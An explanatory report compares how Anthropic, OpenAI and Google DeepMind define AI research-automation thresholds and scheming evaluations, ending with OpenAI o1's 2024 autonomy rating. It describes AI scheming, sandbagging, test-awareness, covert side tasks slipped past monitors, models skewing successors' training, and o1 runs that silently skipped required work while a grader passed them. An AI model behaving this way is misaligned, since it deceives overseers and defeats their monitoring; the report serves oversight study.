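# AI research automation thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: how recent models were judged, and what their scheming tests show

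## What the thresholds and the scheming tests are for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their Claude, GPT and Gemini models to write code for the next generation of models, run experiments and help grade the results. Each company has named a level of AI research ability at which a model needs stronger precautions, and since 2024 each has judged a series of models against that level. In the same documents, the companies usually also report whether the model can deceive the people overseeing it, and whether it tends to. Together, these findings bear on the hope that, for some stretch of AI progress, models will be very useful for research while still unable, or unlikely, to work against their developers in secret.

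### How a developer rules on a model

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities call for which precautions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both revised theirs in 2026. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws have started to address the same practices. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose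 AI.

Every framework lists capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. A determination is the developer's formal ruling on whether a model has reached one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in the most detail. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and, for each test, sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the scores, and anything that should affect how to read them, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for instance by outside experts. The scores alone do not settle the finding, because the group also considers how sound the tests are. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, and may do so without the group. A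 committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need both bodies' approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't specify an office.

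So each developer judges its own model. An online essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that a company with a large commercial interest in continuing should not certify that it may continue. It cites an OpenAI release that outside groups tested for biological, cyber and sandbagging risks but not for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's policy only partly meets this objection. It requires an outside review once Anthropic has judged that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and has cut important material from the published risk assessment. If Anthropic judges that a model is below the threshold, that judgment gets an outside review only if the Trust asks for one or the company chooses to have one.

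The companies also differ in what they do once they judge that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI has two levels for AI research ability, High and Critical. At High, the specific requirement is tighter security, mainly to prevent theft of the model. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not done when it published the framework. Google DeepMind can continue development, but it asks for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk purposes. Anthropic used to tie each threshold to safeguards that it promised to have in place whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own commitments from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer commits to follow alone.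 According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's commitment at the AI research threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap.

A ruling that a model is below a threshold also matters, mostly for what it permits. OpenAI's advisory group may then recommend no further action. Google DeepMind considers a model below all of its levels acceptable to develop and deploy, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm.

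The public learns about this mainly from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety judgments. OpenAI commits in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publishing its findings with every frontier release. Google DeepMind splits the same material between a short model card and a fuller safety report. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months that assesses the danger from all its models together, including some it uses only internally. Developers write these documents themselves and may leave out what they consider commercially sensitive or unsafe to publish.

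### Why AI research ability has its own threshold

Most thresholds guard against a recognisable harm, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Skill at AI research hurts nobody directly, but developers watch it because it could speed up the work of making models better. Weapons knowledge, hacking skill and abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for could then all arrive sooner, and closer together, than the people preparing for them expect. OpenAI adds that its oversight might not keep pace, with new risks emerging faster than staff can find and fix them.

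Another worry is that a model doing AI research helps build and test its successors. Anthropic notes that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies have an opportunity to manipulate both how later systems are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those systems are safe. For example, a model that tends to overstate its results slightly may pass that tendency on if it writes training examples for the next model. If it also helps grade the next model's tests, the grades may not reveal the tendency.

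The end point of automating AI research is recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines this as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Favaro and Clark think aligned models, which reliably act as their developers intend, could solve safety problems that people have been unable to solve. They also think today's rare lapses could compound from one generation of models to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

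The companies are working toward automating AI research partly to improve safety. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher and working with it on the alignment problem among the company's main goals. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on whether a model capable enough to help with alignment would also be capable of sabotaging that work.

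### What a scheming test measures

An AI is scheming when it pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Honest mistakes and open refusals are not scheming. A model would be scheming if, to serve some aim of its own, it inserted a flaw into monitoring software and described the change as routine maintenance.

To scheme successfully, a model needs the ability, the inclination and an opportunity. The frameworks treat these as different kinds of evidence. Anthropic, for example, separates assessments showing that models lack the ability to carry out unnoticed sabotage from evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive. The distinction matters because ability and inclination can change independently. Further training might make a model more honest without making it less skilled at concealment, and a more capable successor might have the same inclination but be far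 better able to act on it.

To test ability, evaluators usually give the model an ordinary task and a forbidden side task, tell it to complete both, and have a monitor (a person or another AI) look for the forbidden one. The success rate measures covert capability, which is how well the model can do something forbidden without anyone noticing, whether or not it is inclined to. Success is not evidence of bad intentions, because the evaluator told the model to do the side task.

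Tests of inclination don't tell the model to scheme. The evaluator sets up a situation in which deception would be useful to the model, perhaps by giving it a goal that conflicts with its overseers' wishes and a chance to switch off a monitor, and observes what it does. Bad behaviour in these tests is evidence of the model's inclinations, though a contrived situation can make such behaviour look more common than it is in ordinary use.

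In both kinds of test, a reassuring result, such as low ability or no scheming, is harder to interpret than a worrying one. OpenAI treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, since better prompts or tools may later draw out more. A model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its real ability. This could make the ruling on research ability wrong as well as the scheming findings, because a model that held back on research tasks could appear to be below a threshold it had in fact passed. If a model sandbags, OpenAI tries to find a test method that defeats it or, failing that, assumes a cautiously high figure for the model's real ability. For research ability, Google DeepMind can also look at how much its own AI development has sped up. To hide its ability there too, a model would have to hold back in daily work as well as in tests.

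Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens the tests of inclination in a similar way, because a model can pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic declines to guarantee its future safety arguments because, it says, AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

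Tests can also miss scheming because it is rare. If 1,000 independent runs show no scheming, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at a 95% confidence level (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, a company that runs a million sessions would see about 3,000 cases. This bound holds only if the test runs resemble real use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

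The tests still have some value. A model that conceals a forbidden act from a competent monitor has shown that it can do so, at least under those conditions. How much a failure tells us depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed and what they did to rule out sandbagging.

### The useful-but-safe window

The hope described at the start is that, as the general ability of successive models increases, they will begin to help greatly with research (level U) before they begin to scheme successfully (level S). This is the window claim. Models that have reached U but not S are in the window, and developers could use them for a great deal of research, including research on how to handle later models.

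The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, models in the window cannot scheme because they lack the planning, the knowledge of their own situation or the skill at concealment, so their inclinations don't matter. In the weak form, they could try, but either their overseers would probably catch them or they are not inclined to try. The strong form implies the weak one but not the reverse, so evidence that refutes the strong form, such as a very useful model that hides its actions well when told to, may not refute the weak one.

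The strong form is about the model alone, so tests of ability bear on it directly. "Would probably be caught" also depends on the model's overseers, so a better monitor raises S and a gap in the logs lowers it, even if the model doesn't change. OpenAI therefore suggests testing the oversight itself, by having people play a hostile AI, or train one, and counting how often the monitors notice. The claim that models are not inclined to scheme fits least well with the idea of ordered levels, because inclination comes from training and can rise or fall between releases. A good record for one model is therefore limited evidence about its successor.

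The official thresholds do not mark either edge of this window, so a model below them is not necessarily both useful and safe.

A model can help researchers a great deal without reaching Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's research thresholds, which are defined by the replacement of human researchers or a marked acceleration of AI progress. If AI does four fifths of a researcher's work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 28% of the time it used to, so the researcher gets through about 3.6 times as much. But a person still has to do the remaining fifth, and AI progress as a whole will speed up by less than 3.6 times if, say, experiments still have to wait for computer chips. Anthropic itself warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A model that helped researchers this much might therefore fall well below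 the threshold, as would a model that helped hardly anyone. OpenAI's High level is lower, since it describes a capable assistant, but a model can fall short of that too and still save its users a lot of time.

A model below the research thresholds may still be unsafe, because a ruling on research ability does not measure concealment. In their frameworks, the companies expect trouble from concealment to start earlier. Google DeepMind has a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to get round basic oversight and use facts about its own deployment. It places this level below its research levels, as the point where risks from misaligned models may begin. Anthropic also has a separate threshold for misaligned systems, which a model can meet with only a moderate capacity for subterfuge, provided that people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive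 assets.

Each case therefore has to be assessed on the developer's ruling and the reasons for it, the evidence that the model is useful for research, and what the evaluators found about scheming. The evidence of usefulness comes from research tasks, staff accounts of how much more they get done, and the measured pace of progress. The findings on scheming should separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so. If a model falls below the threshold but greatly speeds up its developer's research and repeatedly gets forbidden work past a good monitor, it counts against the strong form of the window claim, even if it behaves well when nobody has told it to deceive. If it fails to hide the work, it supports the strong form only to the extent that the evaluators can show it was trying.

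## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds

Each company has reworded its AI research threshold since it first published one, and Anthropic has done so three times in 2026. The meaning of a company's ruling that a model is below its threshold depends on which version applied at the time.

### Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Its closest threshold covered autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to obtain money and computing power and run copies of itself without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint, which prompts more tests but does not automatically require safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research. A model would reach the new threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works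 remotely or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling".

Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of training compute with how efficiently the training methods use it.

The 2024 policy put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a process in which staff compiled a report arguing that the model was still far enough from the threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether staff had shown this. If they hadn't, Anthropic could not treat the model as below the threshold, even if no test had shown that the model had reached it.

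Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, turned the two routes into two thresholds. AI R&D-4 was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to cause the dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from that May, defined the acceleration as two years' growth in effective compute, at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024, happening in one year. Anthropic estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

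For models that reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic promised to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of measures mainly meant to prevent theft of the model. It also promised an "affirmative case", a written argument that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them. AI R&D-5 required at least the next level of security, and Anthropic expected to need an affirmative case for it too.

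The second requirement at AI R&D-4 was more important. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the model, because the worry is that the model itself will sabotage the company's work from inside. So this threshold was already mostly about scheming. Anthropic used the ability to do a junior researcher's job as a sign that a model might be able to do serious damage if it tried.

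Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 and moved the concern about sabotage to the separate threshold for misaligned systems described earlier. The new automated R&D threshold starts much higher than AI R&D-4 did, when AI can replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI R&D-4 was increasingly hard to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0 removed the need to rule it out. The policy therefore no longer has a fixed threshold, with duties attached, for when a junior researcher's work can be automated. The loss is limited because Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus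 4.5, and its new periodic risk reports cover the same ground.

Anthropic no longer binds itself regardless of what its competitors do, because it says risk depends on what all developers do together. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for.

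GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, credits version 3.0 with greater transparency, but is concerned that Anthropic still reports on itself and that other developers may respond by weakening their own commitments. Weaker commitments could affect the law as well as voluntary policy, since company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is a partial answer, because it gives a reason for dropping an unconditional promise but does not address self-reporting. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, since version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic took a step on self-reporting in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for an outside review. The Trust did not use this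 power for the August 2026 risk report, as the AI commentator Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, although METR reviewed the section on AI research by separate arrangement.

### Anthropic's current threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It was apparently still the latest version on 12 November, when Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) found no entry on Anthropic's policy page newer than the August risk report.

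Anthropic considers the automated R&D threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to be able to do all their work for at most $5 billion a year. Being able to do nine tenths of the work would not be enough, even at a much lower cost.

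In the second case, AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research. This covers a possibility that the first case misses. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that AI could greatly speed up progress before it could do everything researchers do.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a baseline year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of growth into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Because growth compounds, an 18-fold gain in one year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate (log 18 divided by log 9).

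The same figures show why doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the overall pace of progress. Suppose computing power still grows 3-fold a year, and doubling researchers' productivity also doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which is a year and a half of progress in one year. To reach 81-fold, or two years of progress in one, with computing power still growing 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

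Even that likely overstates the researchers' effect, because the pace of algorithmic progress probably doesn't rise in proportion to research output. Experiments share a limited supply of chips, and people tend to find the easier improvements first. If the pace rose with the square root of research output, to pick an arbitrary example, tripling it would require nine times the output.

Anthropic has corrected the wording of this route twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, clarified that the phrase meant faster progress.

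The July correction addressed whether AI meets the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to half its usual pace, perhaps because chips had become scarce, and that AI doubled it again. Progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because it wants to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next, and a steady overall pace may stay steady. It therefore added a condition that even greater acceleration must look likely if the trend continues. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

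That decision is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it makes a ruling of "below the threshold" a poor guide to a model's usefulness, because a model that accounts for half of all AI progress could receive that ruling.

The baseline also leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion. The policy no longer sets a fixed period such as 2018 to 2024. Instead, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. If the expected pace is 1 and the fastest such pace was 1.4, progress has to reach 2.8. A past speed-up raises the required pace if Anthropic attributes it to more staff or chips, but not if it attributes it to AI. For the new acceleration, it need only be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part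 of the doubling.

Anthropic may find the threshold met if it observes such a doubling or expects one. It used the second option in November 2026, when it decided that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious and possibly unconventional research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
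- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders, and for training that departs from the published principles for Claude
- assess Claude's behaviour and inclinations systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings, and attack its own auditing methods to see whether they hold up
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together
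- publish risk reports on the state of this work, with a review by at least one independent outside expert.

Anthropic began some of this work long before it declared the threshold met, and had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the bug bounty goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, although that goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

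Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the industry as a whole. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that even state-backed attackers could not steal its models, which would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale of the research institute RAND. It should have controls that bind its chief executive. It should also meet a very high standard of evidence in showing that its models have no dangerous goals, because by then AI systems may have produced or tampered with much of the evidence.

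Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, and the policy calls a model highly capable if it crosses the automated R&D threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. Since version 3.1 of the policy, it has also stated that it remains free to pause for other reasons.

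The definition of "highly capable" fits the first route better than the second, because a model could replace the research staff, while a doubled pace of progress describes the whole company over a series of models. If Anthropic meets the threshold only because of what it expects from future models, it is unclear whether any existing model is "highly capable", and therefore whether Anthropic must yet obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. The first of the two commitments to delay does cover models that Anthropic is about to develop.

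Anthropic may add to these rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development, based on the view that rules against releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

Mowshowitz finds the newer wording of the research threshold "harder to parse but fine", but he objects to changing thresholds at all when a model is close to them. He expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the line. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for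 doing so when a ruling is pending. The timing of Anthropic's revisions fits his pattern. It dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold when it could barely rule out that a model had reached it, and it made the July change a week before the cutoff date for the August risk report's assessment of its models. But the reasons it gave for the April and July changes are sound, and it still declared the threshold met under the new wording four months later.

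### OpenAI

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework in December. The framework assessed AI research ability under "model autonomy" rather than in a separate category, together with a model's ability to escape its developer's control and survive on its own. The category had four levels. At Medium, a model could complete isolated software or machine learning tasks taken from real work, such as resolving a single proposed code change. At High, it could carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. A model reached Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to train with half the computing power. It also did so if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world, or steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)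 despite existing security.

OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it was rated High or below. A High rating for autonomy therefore blocked release unless safeguards lowered it.

OpenAI replaced this scheme on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. AI Self-improvement became one of three tracked categories, with two levels instead of four. OpenAI moved the rest of model autonomy, including long-range autonomy and self-replication, to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting levels. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are also on that list, so OpenAI has no level for concealment at which specific precautions begin.

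A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in AI Self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI doesn't convert this into a productivity figure. If the assistant got as much done as the researcher, output would about double. An assistant who writes code quickly but can't choose which experiments to run might add much less. Using 2024 as a fixed baseline helps because researchers used to AI tools may underestimate how much they rely on them.

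A model reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace must last for several months.

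For a model that reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only the tighter security described earlier, with no precaution aimed specifically at what the model might do of its own accord. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis from the time, lists safeguards against misuse as well as security for a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry. Critical is the only one of the three companies' research thresholds that plainly requires a company to halt development. The value of that requirement depends on whether OpenAI would recognize in time that a model had reached Critical.

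The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that it would not, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the lagging indicator triggers. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months bring 35 months of ordinary progress. With a new generation every four weeks, about seven generations of models would arrive in that time, each perhaps helping to build the next. The essay compares this with Anthropic's trigger, which is set at double the pace. The gap between the two is larger than it looks because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, where ordinary progress is 9-fold a year, double the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, and five times the pace would mean about 59,000-fold.

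The essay also objects that nobody could measure the indicator reliably. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or explained how to tell when two releases represent equal progress, and "several months" could mean three or nine. The essay proposes that OpenAI instead halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. An independent body would decide whether the threshold had been reached. In the discussion that accompanies the essay, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, one commenter wants an immediate pause instead, and the reply is that it is easier to win political support for a red line in the future.

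The criticism of the lagging indicator is largely right, but Critical also has a leading indicator. OpenAI could find that it has a superhuman research scientist before any acceleration shows up. However, OpenAI has published no test for this, so a company reluctant to stop could always ask for more evidence, which would leave the lagging indicator as the only firm one. The proposed time horizon would be easier to check and could trigger a halt earlier, but evaluators would need tasks that take skilled people months, and success on them may not translate into faster AI progress.

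OpenAI might change any of this in the rewrite Constantin reported. The two levels were still in use in 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, the first time it went above High in that category. The announcement shows that OpenAI is willing to act on a Critical level before it is certain a model has reached it, at least where the danger is easier to demonstrate than in AI research.

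### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs) and refers to AI research as machine learning R&D. Version 1 of its framework, from May 2024, set two levels for machine learning R&D. At the first, a model could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. At the second, it could automate all of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which might lead to explosive growth in AI abilities.

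Version 2, from February 2025, kept one level for acceleration and one for automation but reworded both. The acceleration level now applied to a model that could speed up AI progress, or already had, to roughly twice its 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 1 had set the multiple at three, but for algorithmic progress alone, so the threshold may have hardly changed. In Anthropic's example, where algorithms and computing power contribute equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the pace of overall progress. The automation level now applied to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

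The same version introduced two levels for "instrumental reasoning", which covers the abilities a model would need to scheme. A model reaches the first level when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further precautions, Google DeepMind can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. It reaches the second when Google DeepMind can't rule this out even by monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. From early 2025, Google DeepMind had separate levels for research and scheming, with no formal connection between them.

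Google DeepMind connected them in version 3, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced on 22 September 2025. They reasoned that models at the research levels are also a misalignment risk, because these models can act without direction and people are likely to build them into AI development. Google DeepMind therefore extended its safety cases beyond releases to cover large-scale internal use of these models. This extension matters more for AI research than for most other dangers, because a model can speed up its developer's work without being released to the public.

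Version 3 also changed the acceleration level so that it is slower to trigger. The level now applies to a model that has been used to accelerate AI development, with progress substantially faster than "historical rates" as a result. A model no longer reaches the level just because it could have such an effect. The new definition also omits the doubling and the years 2020 to 2024. The automation level kept its wording.

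In version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind merged machine learning R&D and misalignment into one area of risk. It also introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs) alongside the critical ones, and made the level for stealth and situational awareness a TCL. Because that level sits below the research levels, its placement implies that Google DeepMind doesn't expect a long period in which models can transform research but lack the skill to conceal anything.

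Google DeepMind recommends security of about level 3 on the RAND scale at the acceleration level and level 4 at the automation level. It describes these as recommendations for the field and has cautioned that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

### The definitions compared

The table sets out the current definitions, with Google DeepMind's in the wording of version 3.

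| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline | When it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all research staff replaceable | Ability | Staff costs, within a factor of five | Before any acceleration |
| Anthropic: doubled pace of progress | Output, observed or expected | Pace without significant AI help, no fixed year | In advance, on a forecast |
| OpenAI: High | Effect on researchers' work | 2024 | Before overall progress speeds up |
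| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | Ability | Human research scientists | Before any acceleration |
| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Output | 2024 | After several months at five times the pace |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Output | "Historical rates" | After progress has sped up |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Ability | Cost of any AI research team at Google | Before any acceleration |

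All three companies now measure both ability and output, because each measure makes up for a weakness in the other. Evaluators can test ability before release, but research tasks that a model can finish in a test are shorter and tidier than a researcher's job, and a model can sandbag more easily in a test than in daily work. Output takes longer to measure. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research that caused it is over, and the company has been using the models that did the research for months. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording avoids this delay but relies on forecasts, which depend on the company's private plans and are hard for outsiders to check. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a level. These tests suit the automation level better than the acceleration level, which is worded to describe acceleration that has already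 happened.

OpenAI measures progress against a fixed 2024 baseline, so each year of faster progress brings a model closer to the threshold, but OpenAI also requires the model to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's baseline can rise to include any acceleration the company attributes to people and chips. This guards against a false alarm when a company buys more computing power, but it makes the ruling depend on a judgment about causes that Anthropic's own researchers find difficult. Google DeepMind's baseline, "historical rates", could mean almost any period, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had applied it wrongly.

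Top executives make the decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is now less specific about who decides. Version 2 of its framework gave examples of the internal councils that would approve a response, but the 2026 text names none. Each company also allows itself to adjust to what competitors do. OpenAI, for example, may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

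Differences in wording can lead the three companies to classify the same model differently. A hypothetical model might give every researcher the help of a good engineer, raise the overall pace of progress by 50%, and be able to slip forbidden actions past basic monitoring. At OpenAI, it would be High in AI Self-improvement, but its ability to conceal actions would not trigger any threshold. At Anthropic, it would fall short of the automated R&D threshold but might well meet the one for misaligned systems, depending on how staff used it. At Google DeepMind, it would probably reach the tracked level for stealth, and it would reach the acceleration level if a 50% increase counted as "substantially" faster.

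## OpenAI o1, 2024: the autonomy rating and the first scheming results

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI released a preview version, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full model that December. Each came with a system card that included an autonomy rating and an outside assessment of scheming.

OpenAI had published an autonomy rating and a scheming assessment together once before, in the *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024. The company rated GPT-4o Low for autonomy. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic scheming, but its findings on the o1 models were more worrying.

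### The autonomy rating

In the September card, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview Low, the bottom of the four autonomy levels in its 2023 framework. It judged that the model was not good enough at improving itself, acquiring resources or copying its own weights out of the company's control to suggest a Medium rating. In the December card, OpenAI (2024) gave the full o1 the same rating, based on four sets of tests:

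- Interview questions for OpenAI's research engineers, with 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems. On the multiple-choice questions, o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 18 percentage points.
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. o1-preview and o1 each solved about 41%.
- MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions in building machine learning models. With ten attempts at each, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of them and o1 in 24%.
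- Three longer tasks related to acquiring resources: renting a cloud computer with an AI chip, setting up a server to run the language model Mistral 7B, and building a gateway to a language model that checks its users through the Bitcoin network. Neither model passed any of them.

The automatic grader passed a few runs on the last set, but when OpenAI's staff read the records, they found that the models had silently skipped major parts of the work, for example by running an easier model than the one required.

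OpenAI cautioned that the interview questions take about an hour, while real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year. METR's results, which OpenAI included in the cards, also suggested a large gap between what the models could do and what such research requires. o1-preview made some progress on two of seven tasks based on hard parts of AI research. On a broader set of tasks, an early version of o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task.

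So o1 was far from automating research, but it is less clear that it belonged at Low rather than Medium. The framework's examples of Medium ability included resolving a single proposed code change, and o1 could fix about two in five of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI did not publish a minimum score for Medium. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated a smaller model Medium for autonomy, citing better coding and research engineering.

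The evaluators also had trouble getting the models to perform at their best. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, often because the model misused the tools METR had given it. The American and British AI safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), had similar problems with an early version of o1 and warned that one better suited to using tools might score higher. Such changes can matter a lot. For example, GPT-4o's reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 19% in August to 33% in September, when OpenAI used better software to connect the model to the task.

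Another complaint was that OpenAI had not tested the model it released. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted an OpenAI employee who said the company had run these tests on an earlier version that was worse at following instructions. In the card, OpenAI described the tested model only as "near-final". Mowshowitz wrote that he would not be surprised if the correct rating were Medium, but would be if it were High. That seems a fair estimate of the possible error. An error of that size would matter for a model close to a threshold, but even with a Medium rating, o1 would have been well short of automating research.

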